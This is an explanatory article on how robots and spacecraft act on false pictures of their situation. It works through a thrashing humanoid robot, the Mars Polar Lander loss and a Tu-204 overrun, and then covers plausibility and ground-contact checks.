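# Self-checking and common sense in safety-critical robots

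## A robot's picture of its situation and the facts

In robotics, self-checking means that a machine tests, while it runs, whether the information behind its next movement is plausible and whether its designers' assumptions still hold. Common sense means general knowledge of how the physical and social world works, usable in situations that nobody listed in advance. Engineers want both in safety-critical robots, whose movements can injure people or wreck expensive equipment. These robots include industrial arms, humanoids, driverless cars, aircraft automation and planetary landers. Their software has no direct access to the facts, so it relies on sensor readings and on assumptions its designers built in. When a reading or an assumption is wrong, software that contains no error can still command a dangerous movement.

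In a July 2025 test by REK, a robot combat company developing a way to pilot fighting robots through virtual-reality headsets, a humanoid robot hanging from a crane began to thrash. The whole apparatus crashed to the ground, narrowly missing the technicians (Ngo, 2025, *'Fighter' humanoid robot thrashes violently, sparking safety fears*). Cix Liv of REK blamed human error, saying "we ran a full body policy while the feet weren't touching the ground". A policy is the rule, hand-written or learned, that turns what the software has computed about the robot's situation into motor commands. A full-body policy controls the arms and legs together.

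Liv's explanation is the best evidence on the cause, but it is weak. He gave it in a social-media post, without recorded data. He had also asked viewers to make the video go viral so he could pay for repairs, and Futurism could not tell whether the clip was part of a publicity stunt. Unitree, the robot's Chinese manufacturer, had not answered questions when Knutsson (2025) published *Viral rogue robot sparks new AI safety fears*. The robot's model is also uncertain. Ngo identified it as Unitree's H1, Futurism thought it looked like Unitree's G1, and Knutsson's article has H1 in the text and G1 in a photo caption. The figures below are for the H1.

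Unitree gives the H1's mass as about 47 kg. Its maximum joint torques are about 360 newton metres at the knee, 220 at the hip, 75 in the arm and 59 at the ankle. (Torque is turning force, the force in newtons multiplied by the length of the lever in metres.) Knutsson wrongly gives 365 pound-feet for every joint. Only the knee reaches 360 newton metres, which is about 266 pound-feet.

### A similar video with an unknown cause

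Another video of a flailing H1 had been circulating since 4 May 2025, according to Notebookcheck. It shows the robot hanging from a frame at a Chinese test site while two workers dodge its limbs. Nobody was hurt. The two cases look alike, but no one with first-hand knowledge has publicly explained the one from May.

The published explanations are conjecture. New Atlas' *Why did this humanoid robot go nuts and nearly injure its handlers?* repeated a YouTube channel's idea that the tether at the robot's head disturbed its balance and sense of orientation, and that the controller made violent corrections in response to an apparent fall. New Atlas also thought it possible that the handlers had run a program that did not execute as expected, but it had no confirmation from Unitree. heise online's *Malfunction* guessed that there was an error in the code. Fox News' *'CyberGuy': Humanoid robot malfunctions,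 sparks viral panic* later presented the tether idea as the conclusion of investigators, but named no investigators or experts. Unitree appears to have published no explanation since.

There is also reason to doubt that Liv's explanation applies to the May video. In Boing Boing's *humanoid robot goes haywire attacks human workers* (2025), a worker pulls the crane back and the robot stops moving once it hangs in the air, whereas Liv says hanging in the air caused the trouble in July. The difference may mean little, because heise online reports that the engineer switched the robot off after repositioning the frame, which alone would explain why it stopped. Either way, the May video can't support an argument about causes, so only the July test serves as an example from here on.

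### Sensing, estimating, deciding, acting

A robot that responds to its surroundings repeats a cycle, and a balancing robot has to repeat it many times a second. The cycle starts with sensor readings. The H1's sensors include a lidar (which measures distances with laser light), a depth camera, an inertial sensor for rotation and acceleration, and joint-angle sensors. An estimator then combines the readings into quantities that no single sensor measures well, such as the speed and tilt of the trunk. The policy turns those quantities into commands, the motors carry them out, and the movement changes what the sensors measure next.

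Four symbols are enough to describe this. The state x stands for the physical facts about the machine and its surroundings that matter for control, such as position, speed and contact with the ground. The state estimate x̂ (read "x-hat") stands for the values that the software holds for those facts. The policy is π and the command is u. Then

u = π(x̂)

x(next) = f(x, u)

where f stands for the laws of motion. The policy works on x̂, while the outcome depends on x. As long as the two agree closely enough, nobody notices that they are different things.

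The estimate x̂ also covers less than the full state. In LocoMuJoCo's *Unitree H1*, a computer simulation of the robot, a programmer can hide positions, velocities, the forces on the feet, or a weight that the robot carries from the policy. If the programmer hides the foot forces, the physics engine still takes them into account, but the policy has to choose its commands without them. The design relies on programmed assumptions about whatever x̂ leaves out, which are conditions that must be true for the machine's behaviour to be safe.

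### The gap

Let S(x) be the set of commands that are safe in state x. The dangerous case is then

π(x̂) ∈ S(x̂), but π(x̂) ∉ S(x).

In words: the command would be safe if the estimate were true, and it is unsafe in the situation that actually obtains.

The estimate x̂ leaves things out, so a full statement of the gap must include the programmed assumptions. Let C be the set of states that agree with x̂ and satisfy those assumptions. The gap is present when π(x̂) is safe in every state in C but unsafe in the actual state x. Then x lies outside C, so the estimate or at least one assumption is false.

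This definition covers only some of a robot's mistakes. Every estimate is slightly off, but a walking robot that overestimates its speed by one per cent will usually keep walking without trouble, because the same commands are safe at both speeds. The definition also excludes bad policies. If the command would be unsafe even with a perfect estimate and every assumption satisfied, the policy needs changing, and better sensing will not help. Whether a case meets the definition also depends on who is nearby, because x includes people's positions. An arm swing that is harmless in an empty room may be unsafe with a technician within reach.

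### The July test in these terms

Liv supplied two facts: a full-body policy was running, and the feet were off the ground. What follows is a reconstruction from mechanics.

Suppose first that the H1 stands on a floor and leans forward by 0.1 radian, about six degrees. If its centre of mass sits at half its height, roughly 0.9 m up, gravity tips it further with a torque of 47 × 9.81 × 0.9 × sin(0.1), or about 41 newton metres. The two ankles together can supply up to 118 newton metres, so the policy can command them to press the toes down, and the floor's push brings the body upright. For larger disturbances, MYBOTSHOP's *Unitree H1 User Manual*, from the robot's German distributor, describes a standing mode in which the H1 starts taking steps when it can no longer keep its balance.

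When the same robot is lifted off the floor with the policy still running, the ankle command turns the foot until the joint reaches its stop, but the trunk hardly moves because there is no floor to push against. Commands to the hips and shoulders swing the limbs. A leg that swings one way turns the trunk the other way, because only gravity and the pull of the rope can change the body's total angular momentum; its internal motors cannot. The tilt that the policy was correcting therefore persists, or a new tilt replaces it. The inertial sensor registers this, and the policy issues another correction in the next cycle. In the air, a correction can cause the next error instead of shrinking the last one as it would on the ground. The limbs also move faster than they would on the ground, because torque meant to shift the whole body now accelerates one leg or arm.

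This fits the video, but it is unclear which item was false, because Liv did not mention whether the policy received any reading of foot contact. If an estimator wrongly computed that the feet carried weight, x̂ was false. If the policy had no input for contact, x̂ may have been accurate in what it covered, and the false item was an assumption that the robot stands on something.

Alternatively, the policy may have received a correct reading of zero force on the feet but had not been trained on a long run of such readings. Engineers call this kind of input out-of-distribution, meaning that it is unlike the conditions in which a learned component was trained. Good results in training offer no assurance about the commands a policy will give in response. If this is what happened, the estimate clearly contradicted the assumption that the feet were on the ground, and a check for ground contact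 could have caught the contradiction before the motors moved.

A full-body policy could, in principle, handle hanging in the air. *Embrace Collisions* (2025) observes that humanoid research largely treats these robots as two-legged walkers with useful hands, and neglects sitting, lying down and getting up again. The paper describes a whole-body policy trained in simulation to cope with unplanned contacts and very large rotations of the body. Policies therefore differ in the range of situations in which their commands make sense, and the operator has to know the range of the policy in use. REK's policy may have worked well when the robot was on a floor.

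MYBOTSHOP's start-up procedure for the H1 relies on the operator for much of this knowledge. The operator hangs the robot from a protective frame, powers it on, lowers it until its feet touch the ground and its body is steady, and only then activates Sport Mode, which makes it march in place. If the operator follows this order, the robot's feet are on the ground before it starts to march. Programmers need to enter Develop Mode before they run their own software, and they do so while the robot hangs with its motors in a passive, damped state. A programmer who then starts a walking policy without first lowering the robot is running it in a position for which it is unsuitable. Whether REK's staff did this is unknown.

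### Broken parts, coding errors and false pictures

A robot can make the same violent movement for different reasons, and each calls for a different repair. A part may break and no longer meet its specification, as when a knee motor stops responding and the leg does not follow a correct command. A coding error may make the program depart from its specification. For example, a reversed sign could make the software command a push to the left instead of the right. Or the robot may have a false picture of its situation. In that case, the parts and the code all do what the specification requires, but the specification did not provide for the situation.

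Recorded data can usually distinguish these causes. An investigator feeds the logged sensor readings back into the software and compares the resulting commands with those the design prescribes. A mismatch points to the code. If the commands are as prescribed but the logged joint movements do not follow them, the hardware is at fault. If both are in order, the investigator checks whether the estimate and the assumptions matched the facts. No such log from the July test is public, so classifying it as a false picture relies on Liv's account. The May video cannot yet be classified. It would show a coding error if heise online's guess is right, or a false picture if the tether conjecture is right.

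The categories overlap. A broken sensor is a broken part, but it also gives the software that relies on it a false picture. MYBOTSHOP warns of a subtler case. The H1's built-in motion program starts automatically at power-on and keeps sending zero-speed commands, even if nobody touches the remote control. If a programmer starts another control program without first entering Develop Mode, the motors receive conflicting commands and the robot may jitter. Nothing has broken, and each program may be correct on its own, but the assumption that only one of them controls the motors is false.

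A robot's false picture of its situation is harder to remove than the other faults because the usual remedies miss it. A mechanic finds no part to replace, and the software meets its specification, so testing it against that specification won't reveal the fault.

### Mass, speed and force

Software can detect a failed knee motor because the measured joint angle departs from the commanded one. But if the robot's picture of its situation is false, the software may detect nothing wrong with its commands, and the motors will still carry them out at full strength.

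The H1 has considerable strength of that kind. Its lower leg is 0.4 m long, so the knee's torque of 360 newton metres produces a force of 900 newtons at the ankle, about the weight of a 92 kg man. Unitree gives a top speed of 3.3 m/s. At that speed the 47 kg robot has about 256 joules of kinetic energy, as much as it would gain in a 55 cm fall, and it travels 0.8 m in the roughly quarter of a second a person needs to react. A bystander who stopped it within 10 cm would bear an average force of more than 2,500 newtons.

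Industrial arms are heavy and fast, and they carry out their program regardless of what is in the way, as Posch (2026) explains in *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood*. The Machine Record's *Employee Is Killed When Struck By A Robotic Arm* describes a death on 29 March 2018 that apparently happened this way. A 63-year-old worker had adjusted a sensor in a cell with three robots and, to confirm the repair, asked the operator to restart them. The robots ran two complete cycles safely. During the third, the worker entered the pod of one robot, which moved down and struck the worker's head. On this description, the arm repeated a movement it had already made safely twice, and the only difference was that a person was now underneath.

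Humanoids have no comparable record so far. Mint's *The quest to make humanoid robots safe enough for humans*, from mid-2026, reports that their makers knew of no one whom a humanoid had seriously hurt or killed. One did kick a small child in the stomach during a public demonstration that year, and the cause is unknown (Prada, 2026, *Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration*). Humanoids are also getting heavier. Some now approach 200 pounds (about 90 kg), according to Mint, which is nearly twice the mass of the H1 and gives them nearly twice the kinetic energy at the same speed.

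## What programmed assumptions are and how they fail

A policy for a standing robot works only while the robot's feet are on the ground, and on REK's crane they were not. *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin, 2025) formally defines such assumptions for cyber-physical systems, which are machines, including robots, whose software controls physical parts. An assumption is a condition that an analysis presupposes and that must hold for the result to apply to the real machine. It must be falsifiable, meaning that some possible observation would show it to be false, and satisfiable, meaning that it can be true. "The environment behaves reasonably" does not qualify, because no observation would count against it.

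### From the model to the machine

Engineers seldom prove anything about a robot itself. They prove it about a model, a set of equations for the robot's masses, joints and contacts. Li and colleagues connect the two with a formula. Let m be the model and d the data that went into the design, such as training sets and calibration logs. Let w be the real machine and e the environment in which it works. Then

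if Ĝ holds for (m, d), and A holds for (w, e, m, d), then G holds for (w, e).

Ĝ is the guarantee proved on the model, A is the set of assumptions, and G is the same guarantee claimed for the actual machine.

Suppose an engineer proves Ĝ, the claim that a modelled H1 recovers from every forward lean of up to 0.1 radian. The model has a mass of 47 kg, a hard and level floor, soles that do not slip, and ankle motors that deliver the torque the policy commands. A is the claim that the real robot and room match the model in these respects. In a dry workshop A is true, so the engineer can expect the real robot to recover, which is G. If someone hangs the robot from a crane, the proof is still valid, but A is false, so the engineer cannot conclude anything from it about the real robot.

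A robot won't necessarily do harm when an assumption is violated. Li and colleagues call an assumption a necessary condition for the guarantee, but in their formula, if the assumption (A) is false, the guarantee (G) may or may not hold. A robot with wet soles may stay upright all afternoon, though the engineer no longer has a reason to expect it to. A check on an assumption should therefore treat a violation as a reason for caution, not as proof that the next command is dangerous.

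One assumption that Li and colleagues discuss, "no distribution shift," involves all four parts of the formula. It means that the readings during operation follow the same statistical pattern as the design data. When it fails, the inputs are out of distribution, which is one possible explanation of the July test.

### Which assumptions researchers state

To see what engineers assume in practice, Li and colleagues reviewed 104 research papers from 2014 to 2024 on control, verification (proving that a design has a required property) and runtime assurance (checking and correcting a machine while it operates). They extracted 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees by hand and gave each assumption one or more of 14 tags, such as "sensing" or "human behaviour", for a total of 637 tag assignments across four categories.

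| Category | What the assumptions concern | Share of the 637 tags |
|---|---|---|
| Modelling | How the model simplifies the machine, how faithful it is, properties of neural networks | 53.8% |
| External constraints | The environment, people, faults and tampering, outside tools such as simulators | 19.0% |
| Physical | Laws of motion, limits of the motors, permitted starting states, timing | 18.7% |
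| Interface and estimation | Sensors, and learned components that interpret sensor data | 8.5% |

Sensing and perception have the smallest share, though they largely determine whether the estimate x̂ matches the state x. Li and colleagues consider both underspecified. Researchers often assume accurate readings in a safety proof without saying so. They are also vague about neural networks, which they tend to treat as ordinary smooth functions, and many of their safety claims hold only if the machine starts from certain states. Li and colleagues mention a proof by Yang and Ozay as an exception. It requires that at most k of any m consecutive measurements be missing, which an engineer can check against a sensor's log.

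The survey is weaker evidence about deployed robots than about papers. Engineers may have documented assumptions that page limits kept out of their papers. Li and colleagues acknowledge that some sensing assumptions may have been tagged as model simplifications, which make up 35.5% of the total. They also excluded research on how people and machines interact, so the small number of assumptions about human behaviour is weak evidence that such assumptions are rare.

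### The controller's model of the process

Many robots run without any proof of safety, and their assumptions are in the values and rules of the running software. Leveson (2011) gives a more practical account for such robots in *Engineering a Safer World*, where she treats accidents as failures of control. She objects to the common view that accidents come from broken components and that reliable components would therefore prevent them. She thinks this was true of simple electromechanical machines but is no longer true of complex systems that depend on software.

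In this account, a controller needs a model of the process it controls, covering the present state, how that state can change, and how the variables relate to each other. A pilot has such a model in mind. A robot's model consists of its state estimate and its programmed assumptions, and accidents can follow when either is wrong.

A process model can become wrong in several ways. Feedback may be missing, as when a walking policy has no input for foot contact. Feedback may also arrive late. A slow reading might take a tenth of a second to reach the policy, and an H1 at top speed moves 33 cm in that time. Feedback may be inaccurate because the sensor is faulty or measures something other than the quantity that matters. The software may also start from a wrong value. If someone pushes a robot vehicle across a yard while it is switched off, and the program resumes from the last stored position,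 every later estimate includes the error. Finally, a correct model may become wrong because the environment changes, as when the worker entered the robot's pod in the 2018 accident.

### Four kinds of assumption

Designers will find their assumptions more easily if they sort them by subject. Some are about the machine. For instance, an industrial arm's braking distance depends on its load, so if a technician fits a heavier gripper without entering its mass, the arm needs longer to stop than the program allows.

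Other programmed assumptions concern the robot's surroundings. A driverless car needs about 12 m to stop from 50 km/h on dry asphalt with a friction coefficient of 0.8, but about 49 m on packed snow with a coefficient of 0.2. A planner that assumes dry asphalt will brake far too late on snow, even if it measures the distance to the car in front accurately.

Some assumptions are about what people will or won't do. The H1's start-up procedure depends on the operator following its steps in order, and many robot cells depend on nobody stepping inside during a cycle.

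Finally, designers assume that something they can measure indicates the state they care about. They assume that a closed door means an empty cell, and that a load on a switch means contact with the ground. These proxies are easy to overlook because programmers tend to name the variable after the state. Few readers of the code will remember that a variable called "landed" records the position of a switch.

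The proxy assumption is that a machine is on the ground exactly when its sensors signal that it is. This can fail in two ways. The sensors may signal that the machine is on the ground when it isn't, or they may fail to signal it when it is. Two accidents each show one of these errors.

### Mars Polar Lander: a landing signal in mid-air

NASA lost contact with its Mars Polar Lander when it reached Mars on 3 December 1999. The lander was designed not to send data during its descent, so investigators had no data from that phase. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which managed the mission, appointed a review board. According to JPL's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000), the board could not rule out other causes but had little doubt that the probable cause was the descent engines shutting down too early, because the software had stored a brief sensor signal as a touchdown.

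Each of the three legs carried a magnetic sensor to detect contact with the ground. The engines had to stop within 50 milliseconds of touchdown, or the lander might tip over. The designers therefore let any one leg trigger the shutdown, provided that its sensor read "on" twice in succession at 100 readings a second. JPL sets out the logic in detail:

1. About twelve minutes before the lander was due to reach an altitude of 40 m, the software started its touchdown monitor. It kept a touchdown flag for each leg, which began as false, and a separate permission to shut down the engines, which began as disabled.
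2. At about 1,500 m, with the lander still on its parachute, the legs unfolded. The jolt could switch a sensor on for some milliseconds. Two "on" readings in succession set that leg's flag to true.
3. The jolt died away and the sensor correctly read "off" again. The flag stayed true, because no line of code set it back to false.
4. About a minute later the radar detected the 40 m altitude. The software now tested each sensor's health, and would have ignored any that still read "on". The sensor with the true flag read "off", so it passed.
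5. The software enabled the shutdown. With a true flag, a healthy sensor and permission to act, it stopped the engines.

The lander was then descending at about 13 m/s. A 40 m fall in Martian gravity, which is three-eighths of the Earth's, would increase that to √(13² + 2 × 3.68 × 40), or about 21.5 m/s. JPL gives 22 m/s in one place and about 20 m/s in another, and either speed would have destroyed the lander.

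Whether step 2 happened on the day depends on how long the signal lasted. In tests with the lander's own legs and an engineering model, the average signal lasted between 5 and 33 milliseconds. The software read the sensors every 10 milliseconds, so a signal shorter than that could not produce two "on" readings, and one of 20 milliseconds or more always would. If a signal is equally likely to begin at any moment between two readings, one of 12 milliseconds has a one in five chance of producing two "on" readings, and one of 16 milliseconds has a three in five chance. Engineers later unfolded the legs of a sister lander twice in a cold vacuum chamber. The longest signals were 26.5 and 25 milliseconds, so the engines would have stopped early both times. These tests are the best evidence for the board's conclusion, which still assumes that the lander was working properly when its final descent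 began.

The health test in step 4 worked as intended: it was meant to find a sensor stuck at "on", and when its designers simulated one, the software correctly ignored it. But the test checked the sensor's present reading, while the shutdown depended on a flag stored from an earlier reading. A true flag contradicted an "off" reading, and no code compared the two. For the next lander, programmers added a line that resets the flag on every pass.

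### The Tu-204: an aircraft on the runway that had not "landed"

On 29 December 2012 a Tupolev Tu-204 of the Russian airline Red Wings ran off the end of a runway at Moscow's Vnukovo airport. Five of the eight crew members died, and there were no passengers. The investigators' account is in the Interstate Aviation Committee's *TU-204 RA-64047 29.12.2012* (2013).

The aircraft has a limit switch in each main landing-gear leg, which closes when a load of about 5.5 tonnes compresses the leg's strut. The air brakes and the spoilers, which are wing panels that destroy lift, extend automatically only if both switches signal compression at the same time. The thrust reversers, which use movable buckets to redirect the engines' exhaust forwards, also need both signals. Each wheel brake gets hydraulic pressure only when the strut above it is sufficiently compressed.

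So the switches measure load as a proxy for contact with the runway. The aircraft weighed about 67.5 tonnes. For both switches to close, the main wheels had to carry at least 11 tonnes, so the wings could carry at most about 84 per cent of the weight. The wings of a fast aircraft can carry more than that while it rolls along a runway.

The crew came in too fast, crossing the runway threshold at 260 km/h. They touched down 900 to 1,000 m along the 3,060 m runway at about 230 km/h. The landing was very soft, with the left wheels touching first and gusts of up to 11.5 m/s from the right. Only the left switch closed. Without signals from both switches, the spoilers stayed retracted, so the wings kept producing lift, which left too little load on the wheels to close both switches. The crew could have broken this cycle by extending the spoilers by hand, but they did not try.

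When the nose wheel came down three seconds later, the crew moved the reverser lever to maximum in a single motion. The flight manual required them to pause at low reverse and check the buckets first. The buckets had not moved, so the engines pushed the aircraft forwards as they accelerated to about 90 per cent rotor speed. Only the left brakes had pressure. The airspeed rose from 200–205 km/h to 240 km/h, which took still more load off the wheels. A second attempt with the reversers had the same result. The aircraft left the runway 32 seconds after touchdown at about 215 km/h. Both struts finally compressed on the bumpy, snow-covered ground beyond, and the spoilers and air brakes came out as designed. The aircraft hit the slope of a ravine at about 190 km/h.

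The proxy was only partly to blame. The Interstate Aviation Committee names misadjusted reverser controls and incorrect crew actions as the causes, and lists the missing signal among the contributing factors. It found no failed limit switch. Later test flights suggest that the missing signal alone does not necessarily cause a crash. FlightGlobal reports that pilots twice landed a Tu-204SM test aircraft at high speed on the left main gear alone and stopped on the runway both times, though unlike the Red Wings crew, they knew what to expect.

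AeroInside's *Red Wings T204 at Moscow on Dec 29th 2012* reports that the investigators counted four cases of missing strut signals on two of the airline's aircraft within ten days, though its editor queries the number. One case, a runway overrun at Novosibirsk nine days before the accident, was a warning. AeroInside attributes that overrun to failed switches, so its cause may have been different, but the automation again lacked the signal it needed on an aircraft that had landed. The Committee criticises the slow response to the overrun.

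### One leg or both

The lander's software acted on a signal from any one of three legs, while the Tu-204's automation waited for signals from both main legs. Suppose, for illustration, that each leg gives a wrong reading with a probability of 0.1, independently of the others. If a signal from any one of three legs is enough, the probability of registering a false landing is 1 − 0.9³, or 27 per cent. If two legs have to agree, that probability falls to 0.1², or 1 per cent, but the probability of missing a real landing is 1 − 0.9², or 19 per cent. Real legs are not independent, since one jolt unfolds all of them and one gust can unload a whole side, but requiring legs to agree still reduces false landings at the risk of missing real ones.

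Both sets of designers chose a rule that guarded against the error they feared more. A lander may topple if its engines keep running after contact, and an airliner may crash if its reversers open in flight. But neither rule made the proxy itself any better.

### Is a failed assumption a defect?

A designer might object that nothing described so far is a defect, because every design needs assumptions. Without A in the formula of Li and colleagues, no proof about a model would apply to a machine. The lander's engineers had to assume something about their sensors, as they did about Martian gravity, and the assumption that failed looks more obvious after a crash than it did before.

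Engineers can write an assumption down, set limits on it and test it, and it is fair to ask of any design whether they did. The Mars Polar Lander engineers fell short on all three.

The system requirements stated that the software was not to use the touchdown sensors until the lander was 12 m above the surface, a figure later changed to 40 m. This was meant to exclude failed sensors and passing signals, but the requirement mentioned neither. When engineers wrote the separate software requirements, they left this restriction out but kept an instruction to start sampling before the lander entered the atmosphere, so that the processor's load would stay constant. The programmers therefore had an instruction to read the sensors early but none to disregard the readings. The accident is hard to classify because the code violated the system requirements but met the software requirements the programmers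 were given, while working from false information about the lander's situation.

Stating the assumption with a numerical limit would have exposed the problem. "No touchdown sensor reads 'on' for 10 milliseconds or more before the feet meet the ground" can be tested, and is refuted by signals of up to 33 milliseconds, whereas "the touchdown sensors work" is too vague to test. A leg test on 16 June 1997 had already shown signs of the false signals. Two weeks later, the software team reviewed the touchdown code without taking them into account, and the engineer responsible for the sensors did not attend.

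On 4 June 1998, engineers ran a test that could have caught the fault. They unfolded the legs with the touchdown software running, but no sensor signal got through because of an error in a wiring drawing. Technicians corrected the wiring and confirmed that the sensors responded when they pushed up on the footpads, but nobody unfolded the legs again. JPL concludes that teams must repeat a flawed test after fixing its set-up and test decision logic with spurious signals.

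Li and colleagues recommend much the same to researchers. They want every guarantee that depends on sensors to come with bounds on noise, delay and lost readings, and with an analysis of how the result changes when those bounds loosen. Where chance plays a part, they propose a standard form:

Pr over data collection [ Pr over runs [guarantee holds] ≥ 1 − α ] ≥ 1 − δ

Here α is the share of runs in which the guarantee may fail, and δ is the risk that the design data were misleading. With α = 0.001 and δ = 0.05, an engineer claims that the guarantee holds in at least 999 of 1,000 runs, and that the method behind this claim would be right for at least 95 of 100 data sets collected in the same way. This claim is more useful than "robust to sensor noise", because a user can decide whether one failure in a thousand runs is acceptable. It covers only runs under the conditions that produced the data.

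People may not act as a design assumes, even when the assumption is written down. The Tu-204's design depended on crews extending the spoilers by hand if they did not come out automatically, and checking the reverser buckets before adding thrust. The manual told crews to do both, but the airline's checks of its crews did not include a failure of the limit switches, and the available simulators could not reproduce one. An assumption that was true at delivery can also become false later. The Tu-204's reverser controls were out of adjustment, and the companies that replaced its engines had long treated inspections of those controls as a formality. Engineers therefore have to track assumptions during operation as well.

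The hardest cases are those that everyone believes someone has already dealt with. Before the landing, a team of more than 50 senior JPL specialists drew up a fault tree, a diagram of the ways the descent could fail, and JPL confirms that it included a premature touchdown signal. The team had no concerns after the contractor described the software and its testing. The fault was found only after the loss, when a test engineer working on the next lander pressed the touchdown button too early, released it, and found that the software shut down the engines anyway.

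## Plausibility checks and their errors

A plausibility check tests whether a reading or an estimate is physically possible and whether it agrees with other evidence. Comparing the Mars Polar Lander's stored touchdown flag with the sensor's present reading would have been such a check, but no code on the lander did this. A plausibility check can raise an alarm when nothing is wrong (a false alarm) or fail to raise one when something is (a miss). Both errors can do damage. For example, a walking robot that freezes in mid-step because of a false alarm may fall on someone.

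### From range limits to preconditions

The simplest plausibility check compares a value with fixed limits. The H1's top speed is 3.3 m/s, so if the software computes a speed of 8 m/s, the estimate is almost certainly wrong. For *Detecting Execution Anomalies As an Oracle for Autonomy Software Robustness*, Katz, Hutchison and colleagues wrote range checks for a commercial warehouse robot to evaluate a learned anomaly detector. Their rule for the joint that lifts the robot's torso reports a violation if the position is outside 0 to 0.4 m, the speed exceeds 0.1 m/s or the force exceeds 450 newtons. Such rules need little computation, but they miss every wrong value within the limits, such as a computed speed of 2 m/s when the H1 is standing still. Katz and colleagues add, from their experience testing robots, that people are very bad at writing complete and accurate sets of these rules.

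A rate-of-change check compares a value with the one before it. Suppose the H1's software updates the speed 50 times a second and the designers allow accelerations of up to 20 m/s², about twice that of gravity. A jump from 0.5 to 2.5 m/s between two updates would require an acceleration of 100 m/s², so the check rejects it. But a frozen sensor passes because its value never jumps, and a correct reading may be rejected when the robot walks into a wall.

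Software can compare two sensors that measure the same quantity. While a foot stands still on the floor, it can calculate the trunk's speed from the changing joint angles of that leg. Sun and Mao (2026) base an entire estimator on this principle in *Contact-Anchored Proprioceptive Odometry for Legged and Wheel-Legged Robots*. The lidar measures the same speed from the changing distance to the walls. If the foot slips, the two speeds differ, even when each is within its range and changes smoothly.

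Software can also compare a reading with the value it predicts from the last commands. If the 47 kg H1 is moving at 0.5 m/s and its legs push it forwards with 94 newtons for 0.02 seconds, its speed should rise to 0.54 m/s. A reading of 0.80 m/s passes the range check, and also the rate check because it implies an acceleration of only 15 m/s², but it is 0.26 m/s above the prediction.

The strongest check tests a mode's preconditions before the mode starts. Before walking, for example, the software checks that the feet carry the robot's weight and that no other program is sending commands to the motors. The motors are still passive at that point, so a failed test delays the start without causing a fall. A condition may stop being true a second after the mode starts, so the software usually has to keep testing it while the mode runs.

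Stronger checks need more assumptions. A range check needs only a limit, whereas the prediction in the example needs the robot's mass, the force its legs exert and a floor on which it does not slip.

### The residual test

Whether 0.26 m/s is too much depends on how far correct readings normally stray from the prediction. Let z be the reading and ẑ the reading that the software predicted. The residual, written with the Greek letter nu, is

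ν = z − ẑ

To judge its size, engineers divide its square by S, the variance they expect the residual to have when everything works. S is the variance of the prediction's error plus the variance of the sensor's error. If the prediction is typically off by 0.06 m/s and the sensor by 0.08 m/s (one standard deviation each), then S = 0.06² + 0.08² = 0.01, and

ν²/S = 0.26² / 0.01 = 6.76

If the errors follow a normal distribution, ν²/S follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom and exceeds 6.63 in 1 per cent of cases when nothing is wrong. With 6.63 as the threshold, the reading of 0.80 m/s fails narrowly. To test three readings at once, engineers use the matrix form of the expression, and the 1 per cent threshold rises to 11.34.

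A false-alarm rate of 1 per cent applies to every reading, so at 50 readings a second it produces 50 × 0.01 = 0.5 false alarms a second, or one every two seconds. No robot can work if it stops that often. Designers can raise the threshold, and at 10.83 the rate drops to one false alarm every 20 seconds. More often they require several readings in a row to fail, much as the Mars Polar Lander's designers did with its touchdown signal.

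The following table shows the benefits and drawbacks of this at 50 readings a second with a threshold of 6.63. The last two columns give the average time before the check reports a fault that shifts every reading by three or by two standard deviations of the residual.

| Failures in a row | False alarms | Delay, larger fault | Delay, smaller fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | every 2 seconds | 0.03 s | 0.07 s |
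| 2 | every 200 seconds | 0.08 s | 0.3 s |
| 3 | every 5.6 hours | 0.14 s | 1.2 s |

Requiring three consecutive failures makes false alarms ten thousand times rarer but slows detection, and at its top speed the H1 covers 4 m in 1.2 seconds. A loose connector that spoils every second reading would also hardly ever trigger the check, however large the errors.

The table also assumes that successive readings have independent errors, but real errors are often correlated. In *ExoMars 2016 Schiaparelli Module Trajectory and Atmospheric Profiles Reconstruction*, Aboudan, Colombatti and colleagues (2018) used residuals to reconstruct the descent of Schiaparelli, a European Mars lander. The residuals centred on zero and stayed within the expected bounds, but successive values were correlated. One series oscillated, probably because the equations left out some interaction between lander and parachute.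 With correlated errors, one failure makes the next more likely, so three in a row would occur by chance more often than once every 5.6 hours. S also depends on the analyst's choices, not just the sensor. Aboudan and colleagues chose the radar's uncertainty by trial so that the reconstruction would converge. A smaller value would have given tidier residuals but an unrealistic Martian atmosphere.

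### A ground-contact check for a walking robot

A ground-contact check should prevent what Liv described in REK's July test, but it is hard to specify one that does not also stop the robot when it is safe.

Some robots have force sensors in their feet, but repeated impacts damage the sensors. Sun and Mao instead compute the force on each foot from the torques in the leg's joints, and count a foot as in contact when the vertical force exceeds a threshold. They also compute a confidence, which is 0 for forces up to 0.3 times the threshold, rises linearly to 1 at 1.3 times the threshold, and stays at 1 above that. For example, if the threshold were 50 newtons, forces of 15, 40 and 65 newtons would give confidences of 0, 0.5 and 1.

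Sun and Mao use foot contact to track a robot's position, and they tested their estimator on four-legged robots. If no foot has reliable contact, the estimator drops or weakens the correction it normally takes from the feet and continues with its inertial sensor and predictions. This protects the estimate, but it does not stop a control policy that depends on ground contact. Stopping the policy requires a separate rule. A first version might allow the H1's balancing policy to run only while at least one foot carries more than 50 newtons.

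This rule fails when the robot jumps. If its body rises by 20 cm, both feet are off the ground for about 0.4 seconds, and a check that reacts at once would stop the policy just before it has to absorb the landing. Designers could make the check wait for half a second, but a robot hanging from a crane would then thrash for that long. The accelerometer in the inertial sensor offers better evidence, because it measures every acceleration except that of gravity. When the feet carry no load, a reading close to zero means the robot is jumping or falling, and a reading of about 9.8 m/s² means something else, such as a rope, is holding it up. Swinging limbs disturb this reading, so the comparison works best before the motors start.

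If the robot hangs so low that its toes touch the floor and each foot presses down with 60 newtons, the first version of the rule correctly detects contact and lets the policy run. But the H1 weighs 47 × 9.81, or about 461 newtons, so its feet carry only 26 per cent of its weight. An ankle cannot press on the floor with more torque than the force on the foot multiplied by the distance from the ankle to the toes. If that distance is 0.15 m, the two feet together can supply 18 newton metres, while a standing H1 that leans forward by six degrees needs about 41. The policy depends on load, and contact is only a proxy for it. A second version of the rule therefore requires the feet together to carry at least 80 per cent of the weight, or 369 newtons, averaged over a full step. The load changes during a step, but over a complete cycle of steady walking its average must equal the robot's weight.

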